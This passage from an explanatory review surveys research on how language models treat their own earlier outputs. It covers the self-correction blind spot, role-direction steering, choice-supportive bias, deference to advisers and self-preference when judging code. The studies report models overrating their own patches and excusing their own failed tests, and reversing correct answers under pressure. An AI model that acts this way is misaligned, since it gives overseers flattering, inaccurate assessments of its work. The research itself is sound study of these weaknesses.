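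To find out what the model does differently in the two positions, Tsui looked at its activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates layer by layer. For each problem *i*, take the activations *h* at the last token of the error in both versions, subtract one from the other, and average over all *N* problems:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*h*<sub>internal</sub>(*i*) − *h*<sub>external</sub>(*i*)).

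The error is the same in both versions, so its content should largely cancel out, and *d* should reflect whose turn the error is in. Tsui calls *d* the conversational-role direction. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two models examined this way, directions computed from different sets of problems were, from the middle layers onward, much more similar than expected by chance.

Tsui tested whether the direction affects the model's behavior by pushing the activations along it, a technique called steering. To make an internal error look more like a user's, Tsui subtracted three times *d* at the error's last token, in a single layer. Llama's recovery on word problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A push of equal size in a random direction left it at 1.9%, and a push in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Llama recovered from 65.2% of external errors, so steering closed about 38% of the gap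 between internal and external errors. The same push closed about 18% of the gap for Qwen.

Increasing the steering strength from three to five times *d* raised Qwen's recovery on word problems from 31.4% to 60.8% but lowered Llama's on trivial questions from 48.6% to 27.3%. At the higher strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its own earlier text were a user's message. These results show that the role direction causes part of the blind spot in two small models. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) independently describes a user-role direction in another small Qwen model, and steering along it makes the model behave more like a user.

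"Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism, since it moved the activations along the role direction by the equivalent of only 0.09 times *d* in Llama and 0.01 times *d* in Qwen. Tsui suggests that it draws on associations from the model's original training text, where such words often come before the writer reconsiders something.

### A mathematical account with gaps

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the blind spot comes from errors growing as the model writes. They assume that each new token updates a single internal state, and treat an internal error as a small disturbance to that state. A matrix *J<sub>t</sub>* describes how a disturbance at one step affects the next, and the product of these matrices, *F*, describes the effect over the whole answer. The spectral radius ρ of *F* is the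 largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When *F* is applied repeatedly, every disturbance dies out if ρ is below 1, and some grow if ρ is above 1.

The theory implies that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because a persistent error carries the model's confidence along with it. It also implies that a correction word works when its relative push on the internal state, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). It predicts that training on error-free examples leaves ρ at 1 or above, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, brings ρ below 1.

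The reported estimates fit this pattern. Two ordinary models have ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, respectively. Two reasoning models have ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. But the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists, not how large it is. The paper's typical prediction error of 3.2% comes from a line fitted to the data.

The derivation has more serious problems:

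- It assumes that the state at each token is the previous token's state plus an update. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, this kind of addition runs from layer to layer within one token, not from one token to the next.
- It treats an internal error as a disturbance and an external error as text in the prompt. In Tsui's experiment both are text in the context, so the theory assumes the difference that it is meant to explain.
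- The proof of the threshold arrives at κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), and the theorem then states the opposite inequality.
- For a model with a ρ of 1.31, the threshold is −0.13, which any word would exceed. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in this range and say that reinforcement learning must lower ρ first. Yet "Wait" works on ordinary models without any training. They illustrate its success with a ρ of 0.95, where their own theorem says there is no blind spot to remove.

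The correlation between ρ and the blind spot may be worth checking in more models, but the theory doesn't explain it.

### Who is speaking and who wrote it

Tsui claims an effect of conversational role, not authorship. The tested models had not written the planted errors in either version, so the experiment varied the turn in which the error appeared, not its author. Changing the turn changes both who seems to be speaking and whether the model has to continue a reply or begin one. A reply that reads "The answer is 3." is already complete, so the model can stop, whereas a user's message containing the same sentence calls for a response.

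Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to isolating the effect of who states the error by asking for a check in every condition. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's written thoughts and told the agent to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. In the other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. The most effective of these placements raised the rate at which the agent explicitly rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Claude Sonnet 4's rate, for example, rose from 53% to 93%. Each combination had only 30 problems, which they had selected because the model let the claim pass when nobody asked for a check.

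Repeating a claim could also help by showing where the error is. To test this, the researchers repeated the claim inside the agent's thoughts, which raised the rate for Qwen2.5-72B by only 7 points, a difference that could be chance. Setting the repeated claim off with brackets, a "NOTE" or a meaningless tag raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, and putting it in the memory block raised it to 70%. A visible boundary around the claim therefore accounts for some of the gain, and the role accounts for more. But not every outside role helped. For Llama-3.3-70B on maths, the memory block added 87 points and the tool output added 3.

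The final answers changed much less. Agents often worked out the right value without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have never learned to treat their own reasoning as something they can reject. With 30 problems, the researchers could not distinguish changes of up to 17 points in final accuracy from chance, so a moderate improvement remains possible. Correcting an error without mentioning it does no harm in a short calculation, but in a long coding session the false statement would stay in the context, where the agent might rely on it later.

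Chen and colleagues also dispute the importance of "Wait". In 10 of the 12 combinations, starting the user message with "Wait" did no better than leaving it out. But they put the word in the user's turn, where the role was already prompting a correction, whereas Tsui put it in the model's turn. Both results can be true if the word and the role trigger checks separately, as the activation measurements suggest.

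Role may matter less when the model has to reconsider a complete answer. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) showed Qwen3.5-27B a correct worked answer that it had written earlier, followed by wrong advice, and asked it to keep or change the answer. Seeing the earlier answer reduced the effect of the advice by 22.3 points when the answer appeared as the model's previous turn and by 22.2 points when it appeared as another participant's solution. The experiment covers only one model and tests whether it keeps a right answer, not whether it notices a wrong one. Still, part of the blind spot may come from having to continue a reply rather than from whose reply it is.

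### Errors that models make naturally

The 64.5% figure describes planted errors, which is its most important limit. Planting the errors lets Tsui show that a model has the knowledge to correct an error and doesn't use it. But in ordinary use, a model's errors cluster where its knowledge or its reading of the task is weak.

Tsui therefore showed each of three small models its own wrong answers to maths and factual questions as if a user had given them. The models recovered from only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the collection. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 9.9% of its 274 errors in one maths collection, compared with 65.2% of the planted errors in word problems. Without the hardest competition problems, the rates in that collection rose only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

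The formula for *B* isn't useful here because natural errors are by definition ones the model left uncorrected in its own answer, so the internal rate is always zero. The useful figure is how many the model corrects when they are moved into a user's message, which is about 4 to 11 of every 100. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors that the model had the knowledge to catch. The other 90 or so probably include many that the model would make again wherever it read them, like the misread rounding rule in the invoice example.

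Current coding agents have much more knowledge than these models, which have seven or eight billion parameters. They might catch a larger share of their errors when the errors appear to be someone else's, but the errors they still make are also harder to catch. The low rates are a reason not to expect too much from fresh-session review if it changes only the apparent author.

### Continuing an answer and rating an action

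Tsui found that reasoning models have a small blind spot, while Khullar and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce Claude Sonnet 4's self-attribution bias. These findings seem to conflict, but the tasks differ. Tsui's models continue an answer without being asked whether it is right, and a typical failure is to say nothing about the error. Reasoning models have a habit of writing "Wait", which leads them to check the answer.

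In the rating experiments, the request for a rating already prompts the model to check the patch, but the model judges it too favourably. Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily change the standard the model applies, and may even give it more opportunity to defend the patch.

The two effects also differ in how they depend on who wrote the text. The blind spot appears with errors the model never wrote, whereas the inflated code ratings mostly disappear when another model wrote the patch. This suggests they are probably separate weaknesses, although the evidence comes from different models and tasks. A direct test would have one model continue from a set of errors in one run and rate the same errors in another. Until someone runs that test, an agent that catches errors while writing could still overrate its finished patch.

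## How models weigh their earlier choices and plans against outside advice

An agent makes many choices before it has a patch to judge. In the invoice example, it decided early to round only the total, and the function, the test and the final report all followed from that decision. If a user then objects that each line needs rounding, the outcome depends on how the agent weighs the objection against its earlier decision. Researchers have mostly studied how models do this with quiz questions, hiring decisions and investments rather than code.

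### Choices that colour later judgements

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to see an option as better because one has chosen it. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a hiring scenario to test 19 models for this bias. Each model chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random, and then explained what both candidates' neutral traits meant. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (critical) to 5 (approving).

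All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively, and most treated the chosen candidate's traits as neutral or good. In a follow-up, the chosen candidate scored 2.30 on average and the rejected one scored −1.6. When the researchers changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the prompt, the averages moved to 3.50 and −2.3, so the gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points.

Most of the gap therefore appeared even when the prompt didn't say who had chosen, and choice may not explain all of it. The models presumably picked the candidate with the stronger profile, and a strong profile can make a neutral trait look good even to someone who chose nobody. Telling the model that a randomly picked candidate had won would separate the effect of choosing from the effect of a strong profile. The evidence on the effect of adding "by you" is also weaker than it looks, because the reported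 tests compare chosen with rejected candidates under each wording and don't compare the two wordings directly.

In a second experiment, 17 models chose between pairs of options and then had to say which option each feature belonged to, with the full list still in their context. Most were more accurate at placing good features that belonged to the option they had chosen. Larger models generally showed less bias than smaller ones of the same family, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. OpenAI's models also tended to attribute bad features to their chosen options, so their bias towards those options wasn't purely favourable.

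An answer can also tilt the answers to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed either "Yes" or "No" in a model's own turn as the answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about chess. If ℓ is the log-odds that the model answers the second question with yes, the effect of the first answer is

κ = ℓ(second question | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second question | first answer No).

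In each of 22 open models, Armstrong found a single direction in the activations that accounted for most of this effect. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect. κ compares two answers that both appear in the model's turn, so it measures how much an early answer influences later ones, and an answer from a user might influence them just as much. For a coding agent, this influence matters whether the answer came from the model or a user, because one wrong answer about what the specification means can shift a series of later decisions that nobody thinks to connect with it.

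### Showing or hiding the first answer

An experimenter can delete a model's earlier choice from its context, which can't be done with a person's memory. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Google DeepMind, used this to measure how seeing an earlier answer affects the final one. The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, by asking it to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They recorded the probability the model gave each option, then asked for a final answer, either showing the first answer or replacing it with "xx".

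The second prompt also described advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers made up this advice, so they could have it agree with Gemma's first answer, disagree with it or give no answer. They compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer, who uses Bayes' rule to combine Gemma's initial confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy.

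| Advice | First answer | Changed its answer | Confidence relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shown | 0% | 0.210 too high |
| None | Hidden | About 12% | 0.001 too high |
| Agrees | Shown | 0% | 0.090 too high |
| Agrees | Hidden | Near 0% | 0.051 too high |
| Disagrees | Shown | 39.2% | 0.086 too high |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85.0% | 0.300 too low |

Averaged over the three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5% when it could not. (The 12% in the table follows from these averages.) Part of that difference is harmless, because a model asked the same question twice will sometimes give different answers by chance, and seeing the first answer prevents this. The rise in confidence without advice is better evidence of a bias, because the only new information the model has is its own earlier answer.

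Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's bias toward its own answers doesn't come from simply copying whatever answer it sees. When they swapped in a wrong answer on the trivial task of picking the even number, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. The bias also persisted when the cities were fictitious and the prompt contained all the facts, so it doesn't arise merely because text in the context outweighs knowledge in the parameters.

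The effect disappeared when the prompt said that the first answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is some of the clearest evidence that ownership itself can matter, but it conflicts with Ni's finding that Qwen3.5-27B resisted wrong advice equally well whether a worked solution appeared as its own or as another participant's. One possible reason is that Ni's model could reread the reasoning and find it sound, whereas a bare "b" gives a model no reasoning to check, only the knowledge of who chose it. If that is right, ownership should matter least when a model can check the work itself, and a patch is much more like a worked solution than like a single letter.

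*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports findings consistent with the Gemma result. Six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence.

Higher confidence doesn't always make an error harder to correct. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) told models that a proposed answer was either their own or another model's. The "own" label raised ratings by an average of 0.105 points on a seven-point scale. But when asked to correct wrong answers, all 34 model versions in the comparison corrected every one under both labels, so the errors were evidently too easy to reveal a difference. On a set of public reasoning questions, which left more room for error, any effect on correction was small. The label changed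 final accuracy after a wrong suggestion by 0.11 percentage points, with an interval from −1.25 to 1.45.

### Staying with a failing plan

A plan differs from a quiz answer because the agent has already put work into it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether that work keeps agents on a path to a dead end. They built fictional worlds of 19 to 29 documents, in which one chain led to the answer and another to a dead end. For example, an agent might have to find out which organisation an event's curator had founded, while the dead-end chain followed the event's organising committee.

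Before the agent started, the researchers filled its history with ten searches from the dead end and their results. In other runs, they used an equally long history of irrelevant searches to separate the effect of a failing plan from that of a long context. The agent could then search or open a document 12 times in total. It counted as having switched strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

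The dead-end history reduced switching in eight of nine models. In seven of them, the drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, including 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3-Next's switching rate fell much more, from 87% of runs after the irrelevant history to 23.5% after the dead end.

To test whether ownership mattered, Xiao and Yu gave the agents the same dead-end steps in the form of written notes. One version introduced the notes as "the work you have done so far", and the other as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any of ten models. The largest gap, 8 points for Qwen3-Next, was the opposite of an ownership effect, since the model switched less often when the notes were attributed to a previous assistant. Agents therefore did not need to believe the dead-end steps were their own to keep following them.

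This doesn't rule out that models give extra weight to a plan when it appears in their own earlier turns, because both sets of notes came with the user's question and only the stated author changed. In the code-rating experiments, moving a patch into the model's turn had a much larger effect than naming its author. Nobody appears to have compared a failing plan in an agent's own turns with the same plan, in equal detail, in a user's message.

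*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) used a classic business exercise to test OpenAI's o4-mini for escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course because of what one has already put in. The model invested $10 million in one of two company divisions, learned how the division had done, and then split another $20 million between the two. In other runs, a predecessor had made the first investment.

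After bad results, o4-mini gave slightly less money to a division it had chosen itself (an average of $4.65 million) than to one it had inherited ($5.18 million). The comparison is confounded because, when the model had made the first choice itself, the prompt also warned it that its job depended on its judgement.

Barkett and colleagues produced escalation by changing the model's role. When o4-mini played an executive who had championed the failing division for two decades, it gave that division an average of 69% of a new budget. The prompt also gave the executive stock options tied to the division, a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for. A model that plays such a character convincingly may overinvest because the character would, so the result is weak evidence of how the model treats decisions it has actually made.

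*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no effect of past investment in gpt-oss-120B under any of 12 conditions, compared with an effect of about 35 points in people. Its prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be cheaper. Barkett and colleagues likewise gave o4-mini the financial results. Xiao and Yu's agents had to notice for themselves that their searches were unproductive, and they did worse. Current models seem to drop a failing plan readily once someone shows them that it is failing. A coding agent often has to notice the failure itself, especially when its own test passes.

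### Giving way to outside sources

In other experiments, models follow outside advice too readily. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. They told the models that one, three, five or nine experts, friends or other language models had given a particular answer. This advice was right half the time, whichever source it was attributed to.

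The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine advisers had recommended it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. Without advice, the four models already got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so advice attributed to language models added only about five percentage points to the error rate, while advice attributed to experts added about 25. Following nine unanimous experts is usually sensible, and the models had no way to know that these experts were no more accurate than a coin flip. The experiment shows how heavily models rely on credentials, but not whether they would learn to discount an expert who kept getting things wrong.

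When one expert and one other language model gave conflicting advice, the models mostly kept the answer they had given without advice. When they changed it, they moved towards the expert's answer in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the collection. When the expert was replaced by a friend, they moved towards the other language model's answer more often than not.

A model's stated trust in a source can differ from how much it relies on that source. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that, when asked to rate trust, models rated humans above algorithms, by about 16 points for larger models and 21 for smaller ones. Yet in a prediction task with both human and algorithmic forecasts, an agent built on a language model discounted the human forecasts and penalized human errors more heavily than algorithmic ones. It did so most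 when the prompt disclosed which forecaster was human and presented the human second.

Bad advice can hurt a model's performance even when the model has all the information it needs to ignore it. Satla and Nagaraj had models navigate to a target on 96 maps, with every connection and reward visible. Command A, a model from Cohere, reached the target in 136 of 192 attempts without advice, but in only 100 when given directions to a less valuable place. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 153 to 127. The harm came from maps where the bad route started in a different direction from the good one, and bad directions slightly helped when both routes started the same way.

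In debates between copies of the same model, deference is more common than stubbornness. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, let agents answer a question, see one peer's answer and answer again. After a disagreement, they counted how often an agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeated its own (obstinacy). They model the difference as

Δ = [(*b*<sub>peer</sub> − *b*<sub>self</sub>) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>self</sub>)] / *S*,

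where each *b* is the agent's prior belief in that answer, each *w* is the extra weight it gives to an answer because of whose it is, and *S* is a total that turns the weights into probabilities. The agents are copies, so neither one's answer should look better on average, and the belief terms should cancel out over many questions. Any remaining difference comes from the labels.

For Qwen2.5-32B on a broad knowledge test, Δ was 0.608, meaning the agent sided with its peer far more often than with itself. Removing the labels "self" and "peer" reduced Δ to 0.024. Mistral-7B, by contrast, stuck to its own answers on school maths problems. All four models tested are fairly small and date from 2024, but the drop in Δ is large compared with the small effect of author tags on code ratings. Labels may matter more when a model has to settle a disagreement than when it scores one piece of work.

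### How one model can do both

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the two kinds of behaviour to separate biases. A model becomes more confident in its answer when it can see that answer, and loses too much confidence when the answer is contradicted. The contents of the prompt determine which bias is stronger.

The second bias is easiest to see when the first answer is hidden. Suppose a model has confidence *c* in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its new confidence should be

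*c*′ = *c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*].

With *c* = 0.80 and *a* = 0.70, *c*′ is 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. In general it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma needed far more confidence than that to hold its ground:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which an ideal observer keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept its answer |
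|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet Gemma usually followed such an adviser unless it was at least 77% sure of its own answer. Across all adviser accuracies, Gemma revised its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have after disagreement, but only 1.1 times as much after agreement. Ordinary flattery would exaggerate its response to both. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential when challenged, though they did not test this.

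When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, the two biases partly cancelled out. Its confidence was 0.086 too high, compared with 0.300 too low when its answer was hidden. Hiding an agent's earlier answer therefore removes a source of overconfidence, but it can also make the agent too willing to accept a mistaken objection.

Whether a model can see its earlier answer also explains much of the conflict between the other experiments. Bajaj and Tiganj's models never saw an earlier answer of their own, so nothing offset the influence of the advice. But Choi and colleagues' agents could see theirs and mostly yielded anyway, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. The debate format may also have contributed, because it invites participants to revise their answers, and a peer's full response gives them more to agree with than a single letter does.

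A developer can run into both biases in the same conversation. When the developer asks whether a patch is correct, the agent has its own work in context and no objection to it, and Gemma never changed its answer in that situation. If the developer then writes "I think this is wrong", the agent may abandon the patch even if it was right. Both the approval and the reversal are therefore poor evidence of whether the patch is correct. Gemma's reversals did carry some information, because it yielded less when it was more confident and more when the adviser was more accurate, but a developer who sees only the final answer can't easily recover that information.

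### Similar behaviour in people

People show several of the same patterns. In the original investment exercise, published by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw in 1976, people put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Zhuang and colleagues gave their hiring task to 284 university-educated people. Their scores were 2.11 for the chosen candidate's neutral traits and −2.17 for the rejected candidate's. Many of the models showed a smaller gap.

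*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, describes the closest human counterpart to self-attribution bias. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down their arguments. Later, the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong. Believing the argument was someone else's made them harsher and also better at telling good reasoning from bad. Similarly, Khullar and colleagues' models overrated their wrong patches more than their correct ones.

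Models may have inherited the human bias without its causes. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that it may have passed into models through text written by people. In people, they trace it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding contradictory beliefs. But a model could learn from the same text that speakers tend to stand by what they have said, and continue a conversation accordingly, without any discomfort. Bajaj and Tiganj make a similar point about conformity. People may go along with a group to avoid embarrassment, but a model with no social standing to lose must be relying on something else, such as a learned rule that experts tend to be right.

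People and models also differ in ways that a shared cause would not predict. Being responsible for a bad investment made people spend more, but it made o4-mini spend slightly less. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that GPT-5 persisted with its goals more than people did, while Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, gave up its goals too readily. Training on human choices therefore didn't guarantee human persistence, though part of Centaur's result may be explained by its frequent failure to name a valid option.

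Which remedies are worth trying depends on the cause. If people defend their choices to protect their self-image, making it easier to admit a mistake may help, but there is little reason to expect reassurance to help a model. A model's earlier answer can, however, be deleted from its context, which can't be done with a person. When Gemma received no advice, deleting its first answer removed nearly all of its excess confidence.

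## Whether models recognise code they wrote

Deleting the conversation removes the obvious signs of who wrote a patch, but the code itself may still reveal its author. Khullar and colleagues suspected this because placing a patch in the model's turn inflated its rating mainly when the model had actually written it. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from other text. If self-recognition leads a model to favour its own code, starting a new conversation won't make its reviews impartial, but disguising the code might.

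### Recognition or familiarity

The hypothesis comes from research on news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed a model two unlabelled summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. One test asked the model to pick the summary it had written, and another asked it to pick the better one. GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy without special training. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries grew as recognition improved.

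St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, adapted the same training to teach OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B to claim text that a Qwen model had written. As a judge, it then ranked Qwen's text an average of 1.14 places higher than before. A model can therefore come to prefer whatever text it has learned to claim. But the effects were largest when the training closely resembled the judging task, so the judge may have learned only to pick a certain style whenever it sees two answers. Neither experiment shows that models without such training favour their own text because they recognise it.

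Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation, which is that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. If a model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

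Suppose two lines of code, each four tokens long, both add a price to a running total. The first matches how the model would write it, and its tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0625, so the perplexity is 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The second line uses an odd variable name, and its probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is 10. A judge biased towards predictable text will favour the first line.

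A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that prefers low-perplexity text would favour its own output even if it did not recognise it. It would also favour output from another model that writes in a similar way.

Wataoka and colleagues had models judge pairs of model-written answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other model's. The researchers then measured perplexity for six open models, most of which favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. Four of the six were about equally likely to pick an answer with a given perplexity advantage whether or not they had written it. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they couldn't test whether perplexity explained the bias in the model where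 it was strongest.

Later evidence suggests that perplexity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between one judge's preferences and perplexity, when the judge compared answers across languages. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the account on code. They asked twelve models whether given programs would pass particular tests, having already run the tests themselves, and calculated for each judge

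*R* = (share of its own failed tests that it marks as passed) / (the same share for unrelated models' programs).

An *R* of 1 means that the judge excuses its own failures as often as other models' failures. Among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity, *R* was still 1.48 for the nine open models combined (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). It should have been close to 1 if predictability explained all of the bias.

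Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine open models which programs they had written. *R* was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly claimed as its own and 0.72 for its own programs that it disowned. This looks like strong support for the recognition hypothesis, but a judge's mistaken belief that a program is correct could also explain why it both passes and claims the program, because models tend to claim work that looks good.

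### How much of the preference is deserved

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how often models are right when they prefer their own answers, using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models, and the analysis counted only pairs with exactly one correct answer. On code and factual questions, the strongest judges were right 81% to 89% of the time when they preferred their own answer. But when their own code was wrong and the other model's was right, large judges still chose their own roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

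That second figure seems to show partiality, but it has another possible cause. A judge that got a problem wrong probably doesn't understand it well, so it may misjudge anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If *s* is the probability that the judge picks a wrong answer over the alternative, the remaining self-preference is

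*T* = average of (*s*<sub>own</sub> − *s*<sub>other</sub>).

Across all tasks, this control removed about 90% of the apparent bias. On code, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions an average probability of 25.8%, and *T* was 10.3 percentage points. Seven of eleven judges still showed a statistically significant preference for their own wrong code, of 1.0 to 10.3 points. These estimates are rough because each is based on 45 to 147 wrong solutions.

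Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment. GPT-4 was harsher on its own inferior summaries than on other models', by about 18 points on one collection and 23 on another. This weakens the original evidence for self-preference, although the result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior.

The preference that remains after the control could come from recognition, familiarity or shared errors. The results were similar but noisier when the comparison was restricted to models that gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that shared errors aren't the whole cause.

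Shared errors may matter more for GPT-5 in Pombal and colleagues' study. Its *R* on code was about 20, by far the highest of the twelve judges. When they counted only tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed, *R* was still between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. But GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly, and the few mistakes it missed in its own programs may be ones it would make again when working out what those programs do.

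### Asking models which code is theirs

Experiments that directly ask models whether they wrote a text have produced conflicting results. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), Davidson, Surkov and colleagues found no general self-preference; the models mostly claimed as their own whichever answer they judged best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ten models, which recognised their own text at close to chance and attributed most texts to a few famous model families.

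St. Amand and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how researchers ask the question. When shown two texts, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked their own about 80% of the time or more, including on coding tasks. Accuracy was generally lower when models saw one text at a time, and lower still when that text was in an assistant turn. Models also did very well against weaker writers and worse than chance against stronger ones, which is consistent with claiming the better text as their own. Against an equally strong writer, estimated accuracy averaged 60% for pairs and 54% for single texts in a user turn. The researchers didn't control for length, which matters a great deal for code.

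Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, compared models with simple rules, such as always picking the longer solution. Five models wrote solutions to three sets of Python problems: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Seven more models wrote solutions to one of the sets. Models then did four tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
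| Own code in a pair | Pick its own solution over another model's | 29% to 84% correct |
| Single solution | Say whether it wrote the solution | 49% to 58% balanced accuracy |
| Named author | Say which of two solutions a named model wrote | 8% to 82% correct |
| Blind preference | Pick the better of two solutions, one its own, with no authors given | One clear self-preference |

How accurately a model picked its own solution from a pair depended mainly on which opponent wrote the other one. Claude Haiku picked its own solution 84% of the time against DeepSeek but only 32% of the time against GPT-5. Its solution was the longer one in 89% of the DeepSeek pairs and 33% of the GPT-5 pairs. Over 14 combinations of model and opponent, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. Models that write long solutions therefore seemed to recognise their own code, while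 DeepSeek, which writes short ones, did worse than chance against every opponent. GPT-5 scored 82% against Grok, but always picking the longer solution would have scored 97.5% on the same pairs.

For single solutions, plain accuracy is misleading because only a third of them were the model's own. A model that always answers "no" is right 66.7% of the time, which is better than Claude Haiku's 65.7% on one of the problem sets. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore used balanced accuracy:

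balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own solutions claimed + share of others' solutions disowned).

This score is Youden's *J* rescaled so that chance is 50%. A model that always answers "no" is wrong about all of its own solutions and right about all of the other models' solutions, so it scores ½ × (0 + 1), or 50%.

GPT-5 never identified a solution as its own, and sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that authorship couldn't be determined. Grok and Gemini identified most of the solutions they were shown as their own. The best result was Grok's on data-analysis problems, where it identified 89% of its own solutions and 72% of other models' solutions as its own, for a balanced accuracy of about 58%. Only this result and another of Grok's remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

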